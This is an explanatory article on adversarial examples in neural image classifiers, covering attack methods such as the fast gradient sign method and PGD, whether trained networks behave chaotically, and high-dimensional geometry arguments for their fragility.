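# Adversarial examples and the predictability of neural networks

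## What is an adversarial example, and how is one found?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The best-known case involves a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights adjusted in training rather than rules written by a programmer. The network correctly labels a photograph of a panda, but after a change too faint to see, it labels the photograph "gibbon" with more than 99% confidence. Attackers can fool malware detectors and game-playing programs in much the same way, but most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, where the size of a change is easy to measure and a person can quickly check that the picture still shows the same thing.

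These networks correctly classify nearly every photograph in a test set but misclassify near-copies of most of them. This raises the question of whether anyone can predict what such a network will do.

### Classifiers, gradients and budgets

A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, giving the strengths of red, green and blue. Each is usually a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers often rescale to between 0 and 1. A classifier is a function that takes this list, x, and returns one raw score, or logit, for each class. The class with the highest logit is the prediction, and the margin is the gap between the top two logits. A standard formula called softmax converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as confidences. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes.

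Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, two image collections. CIFAR-10 (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*) has 60,000 colour images in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes it a list of 3,072 numbers. ImageNet has much larger photographs, usually in 1,000 classes. Early papers also used MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits.

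Training relies on a loss, a number that measures how badly the classifier does on an image x whose true label is y. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights, θ, to make the loss smaller. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Belyaeva, Chung and Finalyson, 2018), a set of notes from a course at MIT, explains that an attacker instead holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image to make the loss larger. Both use the gradient of the loss. The gradient with respect to the input has one entry for each number in the image, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that number increases. One backward pass through the network computes all of the entries, so an attacker who has the weights can get them with little computation.

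The attacker also needs a limit, since anyone can change a classifier's output by swapping the panda for a picture of a gibbon. This limit is called the perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), and stating it requires a way to measure change. The L2 norm of a change is its straight-line length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The L-infinity norm is the size of the largest single entry, so an L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets every number in the image move by up to 8 of its 255 steps. Budgets have a natural upper limit, because an attacker who can move every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture uniform grey. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed this out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, about an earlier evaluation that had allowed changes that large.

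Norms are convenient, but they don't fully capture what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change thousands of its numbers by large amounts, even though the difference wouldn't matter to a viewer. A small norm does guarantee a small change, though, and using norms makes results comparable. The threat model is the full statement of which changes an attacker may make and what the attacker knows about the model.

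Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right after the strongest attack anyone has tried within the budget. This measured value is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack can only lower it.

### The first attacks

Spammers were rewriting their messages to get past learned filters long before adversarial images became a concern. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) describes such attackers in general terms, by their goal, their knowledge of the classifier, and their limited ability to alter the input. Earlier methods handled only linear classifiers and a few close relatives, but the paper's method needs only a gradient. Suppose a detector computes a score that is positive for malicious files. The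 attacker uses the gradient to change a file in small steps that lower its score, and whenever the file goes beyond the permitted distance from the original, the attacker moves it back to the edge of the permitted region.

They first showed the idea on digits, using a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary. They altered an image of a "3" until the classifier labelled it "7". They limited the change to an average of about 6 grey levels per pixel, and the altered digit looked only faintly like a 7.

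The more practical test used detectors that looked for malicious PDF files by counting keywords in a file's structure. Biggio and colleagues allowed the attack only to add keywords, because deleting content can break a PDF while adding it is easy. Five to ten extra keywords got malicious files past the linear detector almost every time. The attack did only slightly worse when the attacker did not have the trained detector and built a substitute from 100 sample files and the labels the detector gave them.

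Neural networks seemed much harder to fool in these tests. Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions in the networks' output, where the gradient is close to zero and the attack stops after a few steps. When they added a term that pulled the altered file towards known harmless files, the attack on the networks worked much better. The networks had seemed safe because the original attack was weak, and researchers later mistook weak attacks for safe networks many more times.

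Later in 2013 the problem reached large image networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r that makes a network give a chosen wrong label. They minimised

c · ‖r‖ + loss(x + r, wrong label),

while keeping every pixel within its legal range. The first term keeps the change small, the second makes it work, and a search over the constant c finds a balance at which the attack still succeeds. For the minimising they used L-BFGS, a standard routine that is accurate but slow.

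They measured the root-mean-square change per pixel, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. For AlexNet, the network whose win in the 2012 ImageNet contest set off the boom in deep learning, the average change was about 0.0065, or less than 2 grey levels out of 255. For various MNIST classifiers, it was between 0.058 and 0.14, or roughly 15 to 36 levels, which a person can see. The word "imperceptible" therefore applies only to the ImageNet result.

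Random noise did far less harm than adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to MNIST digits that people could hardly read them, yet a classifier still got about half of them right. It got none of the adversarial digits right. The direction of the change therefore matters much more than its size.

They also found that adversarial examples transfer. An image built to fool one network often fooled another with a different design, and sometimes one trained on entirely separate images. Only a small share of examples transferred between networks with separate training sets, but magnifying the change to the image increased that share. Even partial transfer is hard to reconcile with the idea that each network has its own accidental blind spots, and it suggests that networks learn similar rules from similar data. It also means that an attacker can often fool a network without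 access to its weights.

In the same paper, Szegedy and colleagues also tried to limit how sensitive a network could be to changes in its input. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of output change to input change. If the margin between two classes has a Lipschitz constant K, then a margin of m cannot shrink to zero until the input has moved a distance of at least m/K. They bounded the constant for AlexNet by bounding it for each layer and multiplying the results. A small product would have ruled out adversarial examples. The product was large, but it is only an upper bound, and the network's actual sensitivity may be far below it.

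### Many small pushes in the same direction

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear functions. In a linear function of many inputs, small changes to each input can add up to a large change in the output. Earlier speculation had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps together with overfitting.

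Suppose a linear classifier distinguishes cats from dogs in images of CIFAR-10 size. It multiplies each of the 3,072 input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "cat" and a negative one "dog". Suppose also that every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05, inputs run from 0 to 1, and a photograph of a cat gives a total of 2.0.

The attacker has an L-infinity budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. Wherever the weight is positive, the attacker lowers the input by that amount, and wherever it is negative, raises it. Each of these changes takes about 0.0016 off the score, which is nothing. But there are 3,072 of them, and all of them push the same way:

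3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255 ≈ 4.8.

The score falls from 2.0 to −2.8, and the cat becomes a dog. (A budget of a little over 3/255 would have been enough.)

Now let a coin decide the direction of each change. Every input still moves by 8/255, so the altered image is exactly as far from the original as before, in either norm. Most of the pushes now cancel. The total shift averages zero, with a standard deviation of

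√3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255 ≈ 0.09.

To flip the label, the noise would have to produce a shift of about 23 standard deviations, which for practical purposes never happens. Coordinating the signs made the attack stronger than typical noise by a factor of about 55, the square root of 3,072.

An attacker can move a linear score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. If n inputs have weights of average size m, this limit is εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single input moves any further. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear model, a logistic regression that they had trained to tell 3s from 7s. It made errors on 1.6% of ordinary digits, and on 99% after an attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

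A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image a linear function may approximate it well. The gradient then plays the part of the weights. This gives the fast gradient sign method, which builds an adversarial example in a single step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x, y)).

Here ∇ₓ stands for the gradient with respect to the input, and "sign" keeps only the plus or minus of each entry. The method computes the gradient once, then moves every number in the image by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. For a linear two-class model, this is exactly the worst possible change. For a deep network it is a guess, but it works well. With a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, a maxout network (a type of deep network that is piecewise linear) mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. People can see a change of that size, but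 they can still read the digits.

The panda comes from the same paper. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues then added a pattern that looks like coloured static, which the network labelled "nematode" with 8.2% confidence when given the pattern alone. It labelled the sum of the two "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The budget was 0.007 in the network's internal units, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) notes that the change is too small to survive in a standard 8-bit PNG file, so the altered image has to be fed straight into the network as numbers. The result is still interesting as a fact about GoogLeNet, but a threat model that gives an attacker this kind of access is very generous.

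The success of such a crude method was Goodfellow and colleagues' main evidence for the linear explanation. They also moved individual digit images along the attack direction and found that the logits changed almost linearly and that wrong labels filled long, unbroken stretches rather than scattered pockets. This is good evidence that linearity is enough to make a network fragile. It is less clear whether linearity explains all of the fragility, because a gradient at one point describes a curved function only near that point.

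### Repeating the step

When the function curves, an attacker can take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) called this the basic iterative method. Mądry and colleagues added random starting points, and their version, projected gradient descent (PGD), became the standard attack. They also used it to train networks. With an L-infinity budget, PGD runs as follows.

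1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every number in the image by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If any number now differs from its original value by more than ε, set it back to the nearest allowed value. Do the same for any number outside the legal pixel range.
5. Return to step 2, for a set number of rounds. Then, if time permits, begin again from another random point and keep the most damaging result.

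Step 4 is the "projection" in the name. The word "descent" comes from textbook optimisation, although the attack increases the loss rather than reducing it. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 levels out of 255, steps of 2 levels, and either 7 or 20 rounds. Seven steps of 2 levels total 14, which exceeds the budget of 8, so the attack can reach the edge of the budget and keep searching along it.

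The extra computation makes the attack more effective. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to resist attacks, and its accuracy on clean images was 87.3%. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under 7 rounds of PGD, and 45.8% under 20 rounds. Testing the network with only the single-step attack would have overstated its robustness by at least ten percentage points.

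Attacks alone can't establish that no better attack exists, but Mądry and colleagues found some reassuring evidence. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many points far apart from one another, but the final losses were tightly clustered, without outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do much better. The evidence fits the conjecture, although it can't rule out a rare input with a much higher loss that gradients don't lead to.

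Attacks can also be untargeted, where any wrong label counts as success, or targeted, where the network must give a particular wrong label. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review, calls these *error-generic* and *error-specific*, but most of the literature uses "untargeted" and "targeted". The distinction matters on ImageNet, where an untargeted attack may only make the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore also targeted the class the network considered least likely, which produces mistakes such as labelling a dog an aeroplane. They tested their attacks against the Inception v3 network on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The single-step method roughly halved the share of correct first guesses even at the smallest limits they tried on the size of the change. The targeted, iterated attack made most of the correct classifications wrong while the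 changes were still fairly small.

They then printed altered images on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone, without carefully controlling the lighting or angle. The network still misclassified many of the images. Printing and photographing an image changes every pixel slightly, so at least some adversarial examples do not depend on exact pixel values.

### Three meanings of "hard to predict"

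The invented cat-and-dog classifier is fragile but predictable, because anyone who has its weights can calculate by hand which images will change label at a given perturbation budget. People who call neural networks unpredictable because of adversarial examples may be making any of three claims.

One claim is that neural networks are sensitive, meaning that a tiny change in the input sharply changes the output, much as adjusting a decimal in the starting data changes a weather forecast. The panda example seems to support this. In the noise experiments, however, a random change of the same size usually has almost no effect, which would not happen if the network amplified every small difference. Measuring how fast small differences grow inside a network can settle whether the claim is true.

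Another claim is that the network has learned a different rule from the one its test score suggests. Goodfellow and colleagues compared such a classifier to a Potemkin village, a façade that holds up on naturally occurring images and little else. Belyaeva and colleagues argue that this failure should not surprise anyone, because networks are trained to make few errors on average over ordinary data, not to withstand an opponent. The two accounts differ more in tone than in content, since both imply that a high test score is little evidence of how a network will handle images unlike those in the test. Such a network could be perfectly steady and still be hard to predict, as long as people were wrong about which rule it follows.

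The last claim is that nobody can list the failures in advance. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) argues that resisting attack requires good outputs for every possible input, whereas models work well on only a very small part of the inputs they might encounter. There are too many possible inputs to test one by one. Within a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values, which allows up to about 10 to the power 3,780 variants of a single picture. An attack such as PGD can quickly find some variants that the model gets wrong, but showing that there are none requires a mathematical argument that covers all the variants at once.

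## Are image classifiers chaotic?

In mathematics, "chaotic" describes a kind of dynamical system, which is a state and a rule that turns each state into the next one. In a chaotic system, two almost identical starting states move apart exponentially, although every state stays within a bounded region. A small error in measuring the starting state therefore soon makes predictions unreliable, as happens with weather forecasts.

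Kent (2022), in *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness*, gives a simple example of chaos. The state is a number between 0 and 1, and each step doubles it and drops any whole-number part. Starting from 0.37, the system goes to 0.74, 0.48, 0.96, 0.92 and 0.84. Starting from 0.38, it goes to 0.76, 0.52, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16. If the ends of the interval are joined to form a circle, so that 0.96 and 0.04 are 0.08 apart, the gap doubles at each of these five steps, from 0.01 to 0.32. The gap can never exceed 0.5.

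The Lyapunov exponent measures how fast such gaps grow. If a gap of size δ₀ has become δₜ after t steps, its average growth rate per step is

(1/t) · ln(δₜ / δ₀).

The Lyapunov exponent is the limit of this rate as t goes to infinity, for a starting gap so small that it never reaches the ceiling. For the doubling rule, it is ln 2, or about 0.69. Neighbouring states separate if the exponent is positive and merge if it is negative.

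A positive exponent alone is not enough for chaos. A rule that doubles a number and keeps the whole-number part also has an exponent of ln 2, but it is easy to predict, because a 1% error at the start is still a 1% error after a thousand steps. Li (2018), in *Analysis on the Nonlinear Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, points out that this matters for neural networks. Some networks pass every value through the tanh function, which squeezes it to between −1 and 1. Most modern ones use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged, so the values can grow without limit. For ReLU networks, Li therefore studied only the direction of the internal state, not its size.

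### Layers in the role of time

A classifier processes an image in steps, one per layer, and this allows researchers to treat depth as time. Call the image x₀ and the list of numbers that comes out of layer k xₖ. Now add a tiny change δ₀ to the image. To a good approximation, the first layer turns it into J₁δ₀, where J₁ is the layer's Jacobian, a table of the rates at which each output number changes with each input number. The second layer multiplies the result by its own Jacobian, and so on. After L layers,

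δ_L ≈ J_L · … · J₂ · J₁ · δ₀ = J · δ₀.

How much the change has grown depends on its direction. The matrix J turns a small sphere of possible changes into a stretched ellipsoid, and the longest stretch is J's largest singular value, σ₁. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, spread this stretch evenly over the layers to get the largest finite-time Lyapunov exponent:

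λ = (1/L) · ln σ₁(J).

Suppose three layers together stretch one direction eightfold and halve all the others. Then λ is (ln 8)/3, or about 0.69 per layer, the same as for the doubling rule. But a change in any of the other directions shrinks. The exponent also applies to only one image, because J differs from image to image.

*On Lyapunov exponents and adversarial perturbations* (Prabhu, Desai and Whaley, 2018) treats the pixels of an image, read row by row, as a time series and uses the Lyapunov exponents of that series to detect altered images. On MNIST, the detector caught every image from one strong attack but also rejected 16.5% of legitimate images. A version that used only two exponents missed every image made with the fast gradient sign method. These exponents describe the texture of the image and don't depend on any network, so they can't show whether classifiers are chaotic.

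### Networks with random weights

The best case for chaos comes from networks that nobody has trained. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, drew the weights of each layer at random from a bell curve with variance σ_w²/N, where N is the number of units feeding into the layer. In wide networks, each layer then multiplies the squared length of a small random change by an average factor of

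χ₁ = σ_w² · average of [φ′(√q · z)]².

Here φ′ is the slope of the function that each unit applies to its input, q is the typical squared size of that input, and z is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. Larger weights raise χ₁ directly, but they also push the units towards the flat ends of tanh, where the smaller slope lowers χ₁.

Poole and colleagues call a network ordered when χ₁ is below 1, where two nearby inputs become more alike with every layer, and chaotic when χ₁ is above 1, where the inputs move apart. At χ₁ = 1.5, for instance, 20 layers multiply the squared length of a small change by about 3,300, and so its length by about 58.

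Poole and colleagues regard chaos as an advantage because it lets networks compute very complicated functions. When they fed a circle of inputs through a chaotic network, it became a tangled curve whose length grew exponentially with depth. They also proved that a network with a single hidden layer cannot stretch curves nearly as much. They called the behaviour "transient chaos" because it stops at the last layer.

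Li proved that specially built weights can make the exponent of a tanh network arbitrarily large. Li also simulated random tanh networks, found that wide ones often had positive exponents, and inferred that chaos occurs in practical networks. This inference is weak because practical networks are trained, and training changes the exponents a great deal.

### What happens after training

Kent measured the growth directly in ResNets, a standard family of image classifiers whose names give the number of layers. The networks had learned to sort food photographs into 101 types of dish. Kent measured distance as the root-mean-square difference, which is the square root of the average squared difference between two lists of numbers. The attack, a five-step variant of PGD, searched for the change of a fixed size that would move the logits furthest, whether or not the label changed.

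In ResNet18, a starting distance of 0.0001 between images grew by a factor of about 747 by the logits. Since 747 ≈ e^(18λ), λ is about 0.37 per layer. The logits moved by only about 0.07, too little to alter most labels, even though this rate of growth resembles chaos. The factor also depends on how distance is measured. Averaging over the entries makes a change spread across many thousands of pixel values look smaller than one concentrated in 101 logits. If the photographs were 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for ResNets, the straight-line distance grew only about 19-fold.

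Kent then averaged the growth over many images and several attack sizes, and called the result the susceptibility ratio. The last column below gives the natural logarithm of this ratio divided by the number of layers.

| Network | Susceptibility ratio | Exponent per layer |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 781.2 | 0.370 |
| ResNet34 | 790.7 | 0.196 |
| ResNet50 | 854.4 | 0.135 |
| ResNet101 | 893.2 | 0.067 |
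| ResNet152 | 846.5 | 0.044 |

ResNet152 has more than eight times as many layers as ResNet18 but amplifies changes only 8% more, so its exponent per layer is about eight times smaller. If each layer of ResNet152 stretched changes as much as the layers of ResNet18 do, changes would grow by a factor of about 10²⁴ in total.

This fits poorly with Kent's main conclusion that susceptibility "grows significantly with the depth of the model". Kent had better support for it from a set of plainer networks built for the purpose. In the narrowest of these, the ratio rose from 579 with 2 blocks of layers to 3,163 with 32, then fell to 2,046 with 64. Sensitivity therefore increased with depth up to 32 blocks, but a fivefold rise over sixteen times the depth is far from exponential. Kent acknowledges that the growth looks closer to logarithmic. Only the untrained versions came near to exponential growth.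 Their ratio rose from 0.75 with 2 blocks to 109 with 32, then dipped slightly at 64.

The ratio is still a useful measurement. Across Kent's networks, a higher ratio went with lower accuracy under attack (correlation −0.91). The ratio also stayed fairly stable while the size of the attack varied by three orders of magnitude, as it would for a nearly linear function. This agrees with what Goodfellow and colleagues found when they moved images along an attack direction.

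Storm and colleagues offer a good explanation for why the total growth levels off. They trained small tanh networks on 40,000 points in a plane, divided into two classes by a circle. In the deeper networks, the total stretch at the boundary between the classes stopped increasing with depth. Training pushes the outputs for neighbouring points on opposite sides of the boundary to differ by about one. Once a network can produce that difference, more stretching is unnecessary, so each layer of a deeper network stretches less. They also varied the size of the initial weights, so that the exponents started out mostly negative in some networks and mostly positive in others. In each case, training brought the exponents to a spread around zero. On this account, a trained classifier's sensitivity depends much more on the data and the task than on depth.

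### Where the stretching happens

In an idealised chaotic system, nearly every starting state has the same Lyapunov exponent. Storm and colleagues found that in a trained classifier, the exponent can vary greatly between inputs. In their narrow, deep networks, high exponents formed ridges along the decision boundary, with low exponents on either side. The direction of greatest stretching was perpendicular to the ridge. The ridges were fainter in wider networks, and in very wide ones the exponent was nearly the same everywhere.

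They found a similar pattern in a 16-layer network trained on MNIST digits. Typical digits had small or even negative exponents, which means that tiny changes to them barely grew or even shrank. Digits with high exponents were more likely to be misclassified, and networks trained from different random starts gave less certain answers on them. They also followed an attack that gradually turned a 9 into a 4. The exponent was small at first, rose as the image approached the boundary between the two classes, and fell again on the other side. The output of a classifier like this is stable around most images but changes abruptly near the boundaries between classes. Some researchers have used such exponents to try to make networks more robust, as in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (Kuehn and Wöhrer, 2026).

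It would be convenient if high exponents always marked the decision boundary, but Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, proved that they need not. Suppose that two classes are equally common and form round, bell-shaped clouds of the same width, and let r be the distance of an input from the boundary midway between them, negative on one side. For a perfectly trained classifier, the probability of the second class is

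p = 1 / (1 + e^(−αr)),

where α is larger when the clouds are narrower or further apart. The slope of this curve is α · p · (1 − p). It peaks at the boundary, where it equals α/4, and by the time the classifier is 99% confident it has fallen to about a twenty-fifth of that. The confidence is therefore most sensitive at the boundary.

The logit behind that confidence can behave differently. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, penalises a network for giving the true class a low probability. Training with it produces the logit αr, which has the same slope everywhere, so its exponent can't be used to locate the boundary. If the network is instead trained to minimise the squared difference between its raw output and a target of −1 or +1, the output becomes tanh(αr/2), which is steepest at the boundary. The two classifiers agree on the label of every input. Storm and colleagues used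 squared error for their points in the plane, where they saw the clearest ridges, so those ridges may be partly due to the choice of loss.

With three classes, the confidences can even be less sensitive at the boundary than on either side of it. At a point on the boundary between two classes, each of the two has probability a and the third has 1 − 2a. Panahi and colleagues proved that for equally spaced clouds, sensitivity has a local minimum across the boundary when a is below about 0.379 and a local maximum when it is above. A small trained network matched this prediction at a = 0.35 and a = 0.40. A map of exponents is therefore not necessarily a map of decision boundaries. The theorems assume ideal training and very regular data, and the experiments used tiny networks in two dimensions, so they do not show how often sensitivity has a minimum at the boundary in a real image classifier.

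### Random changes against chosen ones

In a chaotic system, nearly every small disturbance grows, because some part of it lies in the direction of fastest growth. If that part starts as a thousandth of the whole and doubles at each step while the rest stays the same size, it matches the rest after about ten steps and then dominates. If image classifiers worked like this, random noise would be about as harmful as a carefully chosen attack.

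Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, compared adversarial and random changes to the same images. They trained a separate network for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes, such as aeroplanes and cats, and used a gradient-based attack to find a small change that flipped each label. This worked on about 90% of test images in the typical pair. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each vulnerable image. At least one random change flipped the label for only 0.17% of these images when the changes could be up to twice as long as the successful attack, 2.6% when they could be up to five times as long, and 41% when they could be up to ten times as long.

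The gap was larger still on ImageNet. The attack succeeded on 94.2% of test images with a ResNet50, but random changes up to ten times as large altered the classification of only 2.5% of those images. Sutton and colleagues describe such classifiers as deterministically unstable but probabilistically stable, because almost every image has a harmful change close to it, though random changes are rarely harmful.

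They proved a theorem that helps to explain why. Suppose that the boundary near an image is flat and lies at distance d, and that someone picks a random point within distance R of the image, where R is at least d. In n dimensions, the probability that the point lies across the boundary is at most

½ · (1 − d²/R²)^(n/2).

For a CIFAR-10 image, n is 3,072. When R is twice d, the probability is below 10⁻¹⁹². When R is ten times d, it is about one in ten million, so 2,000 attempts should succeed on at most about one image in 5,000. In the experiment, they succeeded on 41% of images. The formula correctly predicts that noise is much weaker than an attack, but it greatly overstates how well real classifiers withstand noise. Presumably either the boundaries curve towards the images or the attack often missed a closer part of the boundary.

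Sutton and colleagues also showed that a classifier can be fragile without amplifying changes to its input. For example, two classes might fill balls of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions, with centres only 0.1 apart and a flat boundary midway between them. Although the balls overlap, Sutton and colleagues' bound puts the error rate below two in a million, because in so many dimensions almost all of a ball's volume lies very close to any flat slice through its centre. A typical point is only about 0.05 from the boundary, so a change just over that length is enough to flip its label, and the classifier's score can rise at the same gentle slope everywhere. Adversarial examples therefore don't require the very steep responses that Szegedy and colleagues had suspected of causing them, though steepness may well contribute in practice.

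### How much of the definition applies

A Lyapunov exponent in the strict sense requires unlimited time, but a classifier stops after a few dozen or a few hundred layers. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, lists this among the weak points of the same analogy for language models and concludes that only finite-time exponents make sense there. However, a finite-time exponent depends on the scale of the logits. Dividing all the weights and biases in the last layer of ResNet18 by 1,000 would shrink every logit by the same factor. The network would become less confident, but it would give every image the same label, and the same adversarial examples would fool it. Kent's ratio would nevertheless fall from 781 to 0.78, and the exponent would turn negative. A true Lyapunov exponent wouldn't change, because a one-off factor c adds only (ln c)/t to the growth rate,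 which vanishes as t goes to infinity. In a network with 18 layers this term doesn't vanish, so the sign of the exponent doesn't show whether a classifier is fragile.

The requirement of bounded motion means little here, because an ordinary network with a fixed number of layers has bounded outputs whenever its pixel values are bounded. Boundedness matters in a chaotic system because the same rule acts repeatedly, so paths that have separated must fold back and pass close to one another many times. A typical image classifier applies each layer only once, and the layers have different weights and often different numbers of units. Its paths therefore never return to where they were, and terms such as "attractor" and "basin" are only analogies.

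Trained image classifiers show sensitive dependence in a limited form. They can greatly amplify certain changes to certain images, and the finite-time exponent is a legitimate way to measure this. But the exponent relies on ordinary calculus and would apply to any smooth function. Networks with large random weights come closer to chaos, since even random changes grow in them at a roughly constant rate per layer.

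Chaos makes weather hard to forecast because nobody knows the present state of the atmosphere exactly. In a digital image, every pixel value is known, and anyone with the weights can run the classifier to see what it will do. Small measurement errors, such as camera sensor noise, usually don't change the label unless the image is already close to a decision boundary. (Language models feed their own output back in as input, so even rounding errors may have many steps in which to grow.) It is therefore easy to predict what an image classifier will do with a given picture. Listing its failures in advance is hard, and would be even if every layer shrank every change to its input.

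## Does high-dimensional geometry explain the fragility?

Sutton and colleagues' classifier for two overlapping balls is fragile because nearly every point of a high-dimensional ball lies close to a flat slice through its centre. Mathematicians call this crowding concentration of measure, and some researchers have argued that it explains adversarial examples in general. If they are right, the cause is the number of pixels rather than a defect of neural networks, and better training may not help much.

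### Crowding at the equator

A sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions consists of all lists of n numbers whose squares add up to 1. The squares average 1/n, so a typical number has a size of about 1/√n. That is 0.58 in three dimensions but only 0.045 in 500. We can treat the first number as a point's height above the equator, so nearly all of a 500-dimensional sphere lies in a thin band around the equator. This is true whichever direction we choose as "up".

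Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin illustrate this with a simple classification problem in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*. Points in the northern hemisphere of a unit sphere belong to class A and points in the southern hemisphere to class B, so a perfect classifier only needs the sign of the first coordinate. In 500 dimensions, a typical point is about 0.045 from the boundary. Two random points are much further apart, because the directions to them from the centre are almost at right angles. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives their median distance as √2, or about 1.41. A small push towards the boundary is therefore enough to change the label of almost any point.

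However, the push also changes the point's true class, so the classifier's new label is correct. An adversarial example in the ordinary sense requires the true class to stay the same.

### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, designed a problem that avoids this difficulty. Half of their data points lie on a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, and the other half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point comes from, which it could do perfectly by comparing the point's distance from the centre with 1.15.

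"Adversarial Spheres" trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units on 50 million points, then tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere, and it made no errors. By the rule of three, its error rate on each sphere was very probably below 3 in 10 million.

Gilmer and colleagues then attacked the network with a version of PGD that pulls the point back onto its own sphere after every step, so its true class can't change. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18. The closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. (The spheres are only 0.3 apart, so an attacker who could leave the inner sphere would not have to go much further to change the true class.) The attack found no errors with fewer than 100 dimensions.

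They also proved a bound that links the distance to the error rate. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong. A result called an isoperimetric inequality implies that the errors are furthest from the other points, on average, when they form a single round cap at a pole. In three dimensions such a cap is small and remote. In 500 dimensions, heights above the equator follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√500, or 0.045, and the top 1% of a bell curve begins 2.33 standard deviations above the middle. The cap therefore begins at a height of

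2.33 / √500 ≈ 0.10.

A typical point is near height zero, so it lies about 0.10 from the nearest error, compared with 1.41 from another random point. Any other arrangement of the errors would reduce the average distance to the nearest error. Better accuracy increases this distance only slowly. With one error in a million, it is still about 0.21.

Gilmer and colleagues compared this bound with three kinds of network, including one with 8 hidden layers and 29 million parameters. Whenever a network made enough errors to measure, its average distance to an error was close to the maximum that the bound allows. On this problem, fragility seems to result mostly from ordinary test error. The ReLU network from their first experiment fits this pattern less well, because an error rate below 3 in 10 million would allow an average distance of at least 0.22, but the attack found errors at 0.18.

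The bound does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors, and Gilmer and colleagues trained one. It had a single hidden layer that squared its inputs, which makes the decision boundary an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. The network classifies every point correctly if the 500 numbers that set the stretch all lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on 50 million points, all of them did, and the network had no adversarial examples on either sphere. After training on a million points, 325 of them were outside the range. The network's estimated error rate was still about 10⁻²⁰ because the numbers that were too high and those that were too low cancelled out on a random point, but an attacker can pick a direction in which they do not cancel.

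Gilmer and colleagues started this network from a perfect boundary, but further training moved it away from that solution. Although the average loss fell, adversarial examples appeared after 1,000 steps.

### From spheres to pictures

Photographs aren't spread evenly over a sphere, so Gilmer and colleagues tested how far the argument applies to MNIST digits. They defined a hypothetical set of errors by cutting off 1% of the digits along the direction in which digits vary most. The average distance from a digit to this set was 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. The geometry of the digits would therefore allow a classifier with a similar error rate to have errors about five times further away.

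A related argument applies to real pictures because it depends on the distribution of added noise, not on the distribution of the pictures. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) uses an isoperimetric inequality for Gaussian noise. Suppose noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, and the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong. Each copy is a straight-line distance of about 5.5 from the original, but at least half of the copies must lie within 2.33 × 0.1, or about 0.23, of an error. This helps to explain why attacks need such small changes compared with random noise, although the result applies to the noisy copies and not to the clean picture.

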